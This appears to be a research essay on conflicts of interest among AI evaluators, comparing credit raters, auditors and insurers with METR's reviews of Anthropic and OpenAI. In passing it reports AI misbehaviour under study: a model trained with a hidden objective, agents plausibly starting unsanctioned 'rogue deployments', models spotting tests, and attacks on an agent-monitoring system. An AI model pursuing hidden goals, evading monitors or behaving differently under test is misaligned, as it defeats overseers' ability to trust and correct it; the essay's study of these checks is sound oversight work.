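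The leniency came from how regulators used the estimates. Under the new formula, an insurer needed capital only to the extent that it valued a bond on its books above the bond's expected worth. Becker and Opp give the example of a $100 bond with a 5% chance of paying nothing, which makes it worth $95 on average. An insurer that valued it at $100 needed $5 of capital. An insurer that valued it at $95 needed almost none, although it still had a 5% chance of losing the full $95, which is the kind of loss capital is supposed to protect against.

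By 2012 insurers needed $3.73 billion of capital against their mortgage securities, when the old rules would have required $19.36 billion. They also took more risk after the rule change. The investment-grade share of the new commercial mortgage securities they bought fell from 92.5% in the two years before it to 47% in the two years after. The share barely changed for corporate bonds, which the new rules did not cover.

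In *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry*, Becker, Opp and Saidi (2020) found that large life insurers, probably the most influential companies in the industry, gained the most. In the 2022 version, they add that insurers short of money were especially likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities.

The regulators may have been trying to protect insurers. Higher capital requirements during the crisis could have forced insurers to sell assets at very low prices, and some might have failed. Becker and colleagues accept this possibility but point out that it does not explain why the regulators also cut the requirements for securities that insurers had yet to buy.

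An insurer can prefer a generous judgment because its policyholders, and ultimately taxpayers, bear part of the loss if the judgment is wrong. A hospital that hopes to save money with an AI product could have a similar preference, especially if an evaluator's approval would protect it in court. Letting users choose the evaluator would remove the developer's influence, but it would not guarantee strictness.

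### The rating board that the SEC never created

In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would choose which agency first rated each new structured security, such as a CDO. Senator Al Franken proposed it to stop issuers from shopping for ratings. Most of the board's members would have represented investors, so given the insurers' example, it is unclear whether the board would have been strict.

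The final Dodd-Frank Act kept the idea but left the decision to the SEC. The SEC had to study the matter and then set up a system of assignment, but only "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate" (US Code, 2010). It could also adopt an alternative it considered better, and the law set no deadline for a rule.

In a December 2012 report, SEC staff described three options, according to the law firm Orrick. The SEC could assign rating agencies, change how they earned their fees, or strengthen an existing rule meant to help agencies that an issuer hadn't hired to publish rival ratings. The staff did not choose one. They wanted more research, as reported in Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012), and suggested a round table. The SEC held one in May 2013 but never wrote the rule.

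The rating agencies opposed assignment, but there were also serious arguments against it. As with upfront fees, an agency sure of its income has less reason to do the work well. A board would have to judge which agencies were good, and investors might treat an assigned rating as the government's own opinion and check less themselves. In Gujarat, re-checks gave auditors a reason to work well even when their income was assured, but nobody can re-measure a bond's risk ten days later.

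How the law was written probably mattered as much as the arguments. The plan would fail if the SEC did nothing, so opponents did not need to win a vote. A law on AI evaluators could easily fail the same way if it lets a regulator decide whether assignment is "appropriate".

### Pooled funds for AI

Kalkar and colleagues, who argued for making developers pay into a common fund, have also worked out how to run one. One body would accredit evaluators and review the quality of their work. A separately governed fund administrator would collect the fees, pick an evaluator for each assessment and pay it in stages. A developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications, but could not choose a replacement. The administrator would not see the findings, so it could not reward evaluators for favorable ones. Some of the money would go into a reserve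 for repeating assessments, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could block its use.

In the proposal by Kalkar and colleagues, evaluators would compete for jobs by submitting plans and prices, whereas the Gujarat auditors received jobs at random for a flat fee. Competition makes sense when jobs need different skills, and they would compare prices only among plans that were technically good enough. But a narrow plan is cheaper than a thorough one, so an administrator who judged plans badly would end up rewarding evaluators for superficial work.

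The source of the money also differs. The researchers in Gujarat raised the pool themselves, so the experiment did not test what happens when the assessed companies pay into it. A handful of developers would supply most of an AI fund's money, and together they could press for lower fees or quicker assessments. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose that a publicly accountable body approve the fund's budget and fees.

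The separation of roles also doesn't cover the weakness that the insurers exploited. Kalkar and colleagues sensibly want evaluators to supply evidence and leave regulators, courts, insurers and buyers to decide what follows from it. But in 2009 the estimates were sound enough, and the regulators' formula was lenient. Somebody outside the industry would need to watch the thresholds as well as the evaluators.

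*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a simpler fund. Each leading developer would contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, an estimated $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, would provide the initial money. The fund could start without a new law, but a developer that disliked its assessment could stop paying. Even generous initial funding doesn't remove this problem. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what the company removes from its platforms, but the board still relies on Meta to add money to the trust.

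The Federation of American Scientists has proposed an evaluation clearinghouse, which would stand between developers and evaluators. Such a body could limit capture in much the same way as a pooled fund if it had the power to assign evaluators and publish every result. If it only introduced willing partners to each other, developers would still choose their own evaluators.

In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in finance, health and environmental regulation. They concluded that audits alone were unlikely to hold AI companies to account, and favoured a national system for reporting incidents and an independent board to oversee auditors. Incident reports would help the board decide where to send auditors.

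Even a well-designed fund leaves evaluators dependent on others for models and computing power. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects. Teams that designed their own tests but did not control the infrastructure needed to run them were at most partially independent. A fund could pay for computing power, but evaluators can get access to an unreleased model only if the developer consents or a law requires it.

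Finding enough qualified people to re-check assessments will probably be harder than paying for the work. If an assessment costs $2 million and six developers each need two a year, the total is $24 million a year. Re-checking a fifth of them, as in Gujarat, adds less than $5 million.

### Two older bodies and what happened to them

Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the PCAOB. Compulsory fees from listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB, whose inspectors re-examine a selection of audits each year. In 2023 they found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion in 46% of the audits they inspected. They select many audits because they are risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

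An assessor can get round inspections if it learns in advance which files will be checked. In the PCAOB's worst scandal, the accounting firm KPMG hired some of the board's staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review. KPMG employees then improved those files before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and over cheating in its training exams. Politicians can also threaten an inspection body. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, but the final law left this out.

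The US Environmental Protection Agency and motor vehicle makers fund the Health Effects Institute to study the harm done by air pollution. One committee oversees the research, and a separate one reviews the results. In the 1990s industry groups disputed two large studies that linked fine particles to early deaths. The institute had an independent team re-analyse the data, and in 2000 the team largely confirmed the original findings, against the interests of the industry that helped pay for the work.

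The institute probably benefited from having two funders with opposed interests, because pleasing one would have damaged its standing with the other. An AI institute funded by developers and the US government might lack this protection while the government is promoting American AI abroad.

| Design | Who picks the assessor | Main cost | Who could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's assigned auditors | The researchers, at random | About $1,300 per plant | Auditors, by colluding with the engineers who re-check them |
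| Loss estimates for insurers | The regulators | Fees to two firms, and a much thinner capital cushion | Insurers, by influencing how regulators use the estimates |
| Compulsory fund (Kalkar and colleagues) | The fund administrator | About $29 million a year in the example above | Developers acting together, or evaluators who live off the fund |
| Voluntary fund (Koivula and Tlaie) | The fund | $10 million to $50 million per leading developer | Developers, by threatening to stop paying |
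| Oversight board like the PCAOB | The audited company | About $400 million a year for the PCAOB itself | Audit firms, by hiring its staff, and politicians |
| Joint institute like the Health Effects Institute | Independent committees | Shared by government and industry | Either funder, by cutting its share |

### How long a track record takes

All of these bodies would have to tell good evaluators from bad ones. With AI, it would take far too long to judge evaluators by how often the models they rated safe later fail.

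Suppose a good evaluator's "safe" models cause a serious failure 1% of the time and a bad evaluator's do so 3% of the time. A regulator wants no more than a 5% chance of wrongly condemning the good one and an 80% chance of catching the bad one. Using the normal approximation, the number of rated models it needs is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 × √(0.03 × 0.97)) / (0.03 − 0.01)]²

which comes to about 240. The regulator would expect roughly two failures from the good evaluator and seven from the bad one. Because these numbers are so small, an exact calculation requires somewhat more models.

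Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between a leading developer's releases. At that rate, six developers would release about 36 models a year. If three evaluators shared the work equally and rated every model safe, each would need 20 years to accumulate 240 safe ratings. By then its staff and methods would have changed, so the record would be a poor guide to its current work.

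Comparing two evaluators with each other would take even more models, about 600 each, because both records are uncertain. If serious failures are ten times rarer, at 0.1% and 0.3%, judging even one evaluator takes about 2,400 models.

These figures are optimistic because they assume that failures are independent and that someone notices each one and traces it to the right model. They also assume that society can wait for seven serious failures before acting. An obvious blunder can still hurt an evaluator's reputation, and Duflo and colleagues report some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat. But reputation isn't a reliable way to tell a careful evaluator from a careless one when both have clean records.

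### Planted flaws and second measurements

A regulator can tell good evaluators from bad ones much faster by giving them problems whose answers it already knows. If a good evaluator misses 10% of planted flaws and a bad one misses 30%, the regulator needs only about 20 test cases by the same formula, because these misses are much more common than catastrophes.

In 2015, American news outlets reported that undercover investigators had got mock weapons or explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Nobody had hijacked an airliner leaving an American airport since 2001, so the problem was hard to see from the screeners' track record.

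Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained an AI model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, which suggests that such tests can show how much access an evaluator needs. But all the teams knew there was something to find, unlike an evaluator doing a routine assessment.

Kalkar and colleagues would therefore slip test cases into evaluators' ordinary work where possible, as some forensic laboratories do. A developer could hand over a model with a hidden flaw, or a set of training records with one suspicious run removed. Only the oversight body and a few of the developer's employees would know. This would be hard to arrange for an embedded team that talks to the developer's staff every day, and the developer might tip off an evaluator it liked. Evaluators might also learn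 to spot the planted cases, as models learn to spot tests.

Planted flaws show whether an evaluator can find a danger that someone thought of in advance. They are weaker evidence of whether it would report a real danger that embarrassed the developer, because an evaluator that suspects a test has reason to be strict. Catching evaluators that go easy on developers requires unannounced re-checks of real assessments, and the team doing them should choose its own methods so that it doesn't repeat the original team's mistakes. Given the KPMG case, it would also be wise to draw the sample only after the assessments are finished and the files are locked.

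## What the record of AI evaluators shows so far

The three finance cases led to twenty predictions about AI evaluators. Testing them requires distinguishing a conflict of interest, which gives an evaluator a reason to lean one way, from a distorted verdict, which differs from what the evaluator would have published without that reason. Anyone can document a conflict from contracts and funding announcements, but detecting a distorted verdict usually takes a second measurement or an insider's account, and few of either exist in AI.

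In the table, predictions that overlap share a row.

| Prediction | Drawn from | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators favour their largest clients | Ratings | Untested |
| Developers that seek several opinions publish the kindest | Ratings | Borne out on one leaderboard |
| Evaluators bend their own methods and re-check failures harder than passes | Ratings | Untested |
| Developers adjust models or documents to fit a known test | Ratings, proxy advice | Borne out on one leaderboard |
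| More evaluators means stricter verdicts only if developers can't pick among them or users can judge their work | All three | Untested |
| Evaluators with the same methods make the same mistakes | Ratings, proxy advice | Untested |
| Evaluators leave bad news out | Analysts | Borne out for one evaluator |
| Bad news comes out later than good news | Analysts | Untested |
| Mild evaluators get better access | Analysts | Contradicted for one evaluator |
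| Close access brings accuracy and a favourable tilt | Analysts | Untested, with one case against |
| Gentler staff get better jobs | Analysts | Untested |
| Specialists see through mild wording and others don't | Analysts | Untested |
| A verdict with legal force sells whatever its quality, displaces users' own tests and spreads its mistakes | Proxy advice | Untested |
| One or two evaluators dominate | Proxy advice | Untested |
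| Developers campaign against their critics | Proxy advice | Untested, with one disputed case |
| An evaluator under pressure publishes data without a conclusion | Proxy advice | Untested |

### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic's contract with Accenture is a clear example of a developer paying its own evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly, and that the company's announcement described pooled or government funding as better but not yet available. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards.

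Anthropic and Accenture already did a lot of business together. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Because Accenture earns money by helping other companies install Claude, a finding that Claude was unsafe could cost it sales. A pooled fund would not remove that conflict, since Accenture would still sell Claude-related services whoever paid for the evaluation.

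In October Anthropic set out a test of independence, under which evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. For Accenture, it would be more useful to measure how much Faculty and the Claude practice depend on Anthropic than how much the whole company does. Even if Accenture received all of the $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest over five years, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion, so it could argue that it passes. But Enron's fees were also well under 1% of Arthur Andersen's worldwide revenue, and they mattered far more to the Houston office that handled the audit.

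All of this is evidence of a conflict of interest. Nobody has tested whether it distorts Accenture's verdicts, which would require comparing them with those of another evaluator that had the same access.

Goodfire's position at OpenAI is stranger because its incentives conflict. OpenAI's reported interest in buying the company gave Goodfire a reason to stay on good terms with it, though the refusal that Mowshowitz relays counts somewhat in Goodfire's favour. But Goodfire also has a financial tie to OpenAI's closest rival, Anthropic, which took part in its April 2025 funding round. Goodfire's findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, so outsiders may never be able to tell whether either relationship mattered.

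The research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard, unpublished mathematics problems, in November 2024. On 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had most of the problems and solutions, with a verbal agreement not to train on them. Epoch's contract had kept it from disclosing the funding earlier, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it. Epoch later admitted that it should have pushed harder for the right to tell them.

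In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of o3, which scored only about 10%. The drop could have happened without wrongdoing by OpenAI, because the released model differed from the one in the announcement, OpenAI had probably used more computing power in its own test, and Epoch had changed the set of problems.

Epoch has since said publicly which parts of the benchmark OpenAI can see, and it holds back some problems as a check. In January 2026 it tested GPT-5.2 Pro on the hardest tier. The model solved 10 of the 20 problems that Epoch had held back and 5 of the 28 that OpenAI had access to. If OpenAI had trained on the problems it had, the model should have done better on those than on the others. The conflict and the concealment were real, but this direct check found no sign of a distorted score. It isn't proof, because the two groups of problems may differ in difficulty.

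METR takes no fee from developers, but its home page lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have provided access and free tokens (units of model use). METR uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Losing one company's tokens would be easier to survive than losing a main client. Still, Anthropic's test covers operational dependence, and an evaluator that uses a developer's models for its everyday work depends on that developer to some extent.

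### Picking the best of many scores

Chatbot Arena ranks models by showing users two anonymous answers and asking which is better. Its operators let developers privately test unreleased models there. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, and that developers did not have to publish scores they disliked. To see how much luck affected a score, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 17 points apart. By the arithmetic used for credit ratings, the best of 27 equally good variants might beat their average by 25 to 30 points through luck alone, although a single pair is weak evidence for this estimate.

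Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Arena's operators replied that private testing was open to every developer and that it was fair for a company to release the version people liked best. Their reply has some merit because some of the difference between variants is real, and if the released model collects new votes, the effect of early luck should fade.

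A leaderboard with fresh votes can still mislead if the model it ranks is not the one people can use. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4, tuned for conversation, reached second place on Arena's leaderboard. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. Arena changed its rules and said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

This episode supports two predictions drawn from credit ratings, one about publishing the most favorable opinion and one about fitting a model to a known test, but only for leaderboards, where it is easy to make another attempt. A developer could hardly commission 27 risk assessments from METR in secret, and the nearest equivalent is a right to veto publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to stop METR from publishing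 the review or to redact any of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed only minor wording and its description of methods, not its conclusions. This is reassuring about that review but not about any that never appeared, because readers would have no way to notice a veto. Anthropic has given up the veto under its newer arrangement with METR.

Arena has become a company that sells evaluation services to customers that include AI developers. It now resembles a rating agency more than it did in 2025, and it would be worth comparing its paying customers' scores with the same models' results on other tests.

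### What METR left out

METR itself supplied the best evidence that dependence on access affects what an evaluator publishes. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used their own AI agents internally. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

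METR then explained how its need for good working relationships had shaped the project. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

METR describes holding back unflattering claims but doesn't describe similar restraint with flattering ones. A careful editor might make each omission, since leaving out a weak claim is usually good practice, but omitting only unflattering claims skews a report. Suppose a draft contains six borderline claims, three flattering to a company and three unflattering. If only the unflattering ones are cut, every remaining sentence is defensible, but the overall impression is too favorable. Stock analysts who stopped covering companies they disliked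 skewed the published record in much the same way.

The companies could also leave the project silently at any point before they approved the release of their private information. Four took part to the end, but readers can't tell whether another began and withdrew after seeing METR's findings.

By METR's own account, the prediction that evaluators would leave out bad news was correct. METR stands by its conclusions, however, and nobody has shown that they would otherwise have been different. The participants had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on earlier arrangements. The evidence exists only because METR volunteered it, and an evaluator that made the same choices without disclosing them would look better.

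### When METR disagreed with Anthropic

METR has publicly criticised Anthropic several times. METR (2026) concluded in May that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests.

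Anthropic planned changes to its report in response. METR wrote a second review to reflect those changes but told readers to rely on the first, which judged the report as METR first received it. A captured assessor would be expected to do the opposite, since the second review would have been easier to promote.

The next disagreement concerned the speed of Anthropic's research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version. There it gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought more likely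 too high than too low, but said an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had by then done its own investigation, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on tests, computing power, headcount and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic's models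 were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on expectations for future models rather than observations of current ones. METR may have influenced the decision, but the timing doesn't show whether it did, because Anthropic had already told investors that it might meet the threshold imminently.

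This is the best evidence against the prediction that close access makes an evaluator too favourable overall. The team with the deepest access any outsider had been given reached a more worrying conclusion than the developer had offered the public. However, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and investors may well welcome the faster research that worries people concerned about safety, so the finding may not have been entirely unwelcome to the company. It is harder to see how Anthropic would benefit from the criticism that its public wording was too uninformative.

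A second complication is that in both of these disputes METR faulted Anthropic's argument but accepted that the risk was low. It may have been right both times, but a captured evaluator could also criticise the reasoning while always accepting the conclusion. The absence of a catastrophe doesn't show which explanation is correct. A case where METR concluded that a risk was too high and the developer went ahead anyway would be more informative.

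How much METR can learn also depends on the project. For its pre-release assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It ran a few of its own tests over ten business days. If Anthropic's figures had been biased, METR's assessment would probably have been biased in the same direction. METR also worked from the developer's drafts in its first review of this kind, the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), where it acknowledged that its methods would not have withstood a developer that tried to game them.

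### What the redactions cost readers

Redactions have grown as evaluators have gained deeper access. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, the redactions were minor. METR's Lucas Sato said they covered details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report, and that none had affected the conclusions. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

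Redactions can reflect greater access as well as greater secrecy, because an evaluator that sees little has little to redact. Anthropic said the cuts were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a believable reason to withhold data on how it trains its models. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and it was free to state its main conclusions.

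METR's main public measure, an index that combines many benchmarks, showed Anthropic's progress running at 1.9 times the earlier rate. When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. METR said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Readers need other evidence to choose between the two figures, and Anthropic removed much of it. METR warned that the removed evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so outside experts might have read it differently.

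Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. If so, the redactions made an alarming conclusion look weaker than it was. He accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all, but wants Congress to obtain the full version. Congress could use a subpoena to settle whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusion, and if it kept that evidence confidential, Anthropic's competitors would not see it.

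### Did criticism cost METR its access?

Anthropic and OpenAI gave METR more access or further work after it scrutinized them, although the experience of stock analysts suggested that developers would reward mild evaluators with better access. After a harsh review in May, Anthropic let METR study its research data from August and gave it access close to an employee's in October. OpenAI brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and signed it up for further work in November after METR published a detailed report in late August. Between the report and the new work, according to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and reported several new weaknesses.

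METR may be an exception. It is well known, both companies had publicly promised to give outsiders access, and journalists would have noticed if either had dropped METR after a bad review. A new evaluator that published one harsh report could lose its access without any press coverage. METR's case therefore contradicts the prediction but doesn't settle whether it holds for other evaluators.

The timing of METR's reviews loosely fits another prediction, that bad news gets delayed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear, and METR published it nine days after receiving the version it reviewed. The harsher review of the February report came out in May. Of the two reviews of the August report, the one that disagreed more sharply was again the later, by 16 days. But it drew on the eleven-week investigation, while the earlier review, by Jurkovic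 and colleagues, used only the report itself, and they described it as relatively lightweight. Thorough reviewers take longer and find more to criticise, so two pairs of dates can't show that METR or Anthropic delayed bad news.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator can keep its access while the people who talk to it come under pressure. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

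OpenAI said that an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say what information was involved.

Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired because of the way he communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests. The letter also warned that the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from speaking openly.

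The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Korbak could have been doing his job and still have shared something that OpenAI's policy forbade. Without knowing what he sent, outsiders can't say whether OpenAI enforced an ordinary rule or punished a useful source. There is also no sign that the dispute changed METR's report, which had come out more than a month earlier.

The effect on the next investigation could be larger. Employees who are unsure what they may disclose will probably say less than the rules allow, and an evaluator can't tell how many conversations didn't happen as a result. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by publishing examples of what staff may and may not tell an evaluator. The limits it later placed on Apollo's conversations with employees do set a clear boundary, but a narrow one.

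Two of the three have also moved from evaluators to a developer. Korbak worked at the UK's AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research when they led a 2025 paper on monitoring models' written reasoning, and OpenAI then hired both. Neither seems to have been hired for being lenient, but two cases are too few to show whether leniency helps an evaluator's career. Hong and Kubik used data on about 12,000 stock analysts to find that optimists got ahead, and AI evaluation employs far fewer people.

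### Friends, shared offices and a shared outlook

Gyges bases part of the case against METR on METR's own disclosures. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it were held to the standard for accountants, who generally have a conflict of interest if they have lived with or dated the people they audit.

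This is a fair account of METR's conflicts, but Gyges goes further and concludes that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic at all. Friendship evidently didn't prevent METR from publishing, seven weeks after the essay appeared, its finding that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the redacted evidence, wrote in her own name that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. Her reading was firmer than her colleagues' wording, a small example of a specialist hearing a stronger warning in mild language than a layperson might.

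However, the acceleration finding is a poor test of whether shared beliefs bias evaluators. Many people at both METR and Anthropic think that AI could soon automate AI research and that this would be dangerous. A report that this automation is happening fast challenges Anthropic's public wording but not that shared view. A harder test would be evidence that the risks both organisations worry about most were smaller than they thought, or that both had neglected a different risk, such as damage to users' mental health.

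There is some evidence that METR did not simply find what it expected. Mowshowitz writes that its team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, and that the result surprised many others too. He takes this as a sign that they had all been too slow to believe what developers were saying. The surprise could equally suggest that outside researchers share assumptions and so make the same mistakes, as the rating agencies did with house prices. But one forecast that turned out too low isn't enough to establish this, and METR corrected it as soon as it saw the data.

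### Pressure on critics

Public critics have no access to lose, but developers can still make their work harder. In October 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, including the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the AI Safety Index. The subpoenas arose from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and the company said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind his allies' campaigns. The question had some basis in the institute's case, because Musk had given it large donations. The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, was also subpoenaed, and Tyler Johnston, who runs it, said the dispute had left it unable to get insurance.

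Outsiders can't see OpenAI's motives, so they can't tell whether this was a campaign against critics or a normal part of a lawsuit. The pressure did not silence the institute, which published a new edition of its index two months later. The White House's pause on public reports controlled government testers more directly, and it applied to favourable and unfavourable reports alike.

These critics all kept stating conclusions, whereas Glass Lewis plans to stop doing so in its voting advice and publish only data. In November, METR was in nearly the opposite position from the one Glass Lewis plans to take, because it could publish its conclusion but not its evidence.

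### Predictions that need a law or a larger market

Several predictions drawn from proxy advice assume that an evaluator's verdict legally protects the people who rely on it. No American law yet provides that protection on any scale for verdicts on frontier models. Connecticut's pilot and California's SB 813 could supply early evidence once verifiers start work under them. Finding out whether legal protection leads hospitals or insurers to do less of their own testing requires a count of those tests from before the protection takes effect, so the counting would need to start now.

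METR already looks a little like a dominant adviser. It has assessed or is assessing models at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and no other non-profit has published findings from such deep access to several of them. But it gained this position through reputation and early entry, not because a law favoured it. Apollo and Transluce also have assignments at OpenAI but have yet to report on them. Their reports will not show whether a newcomer makes METR franker, because they need OpenAI's permission too. The three evaluators' assignments there also differ, so they will not produce rival verdicts. A comparison like the one between state and federal bank supervisors would require OpenAI to give two of them the same question and evidence.
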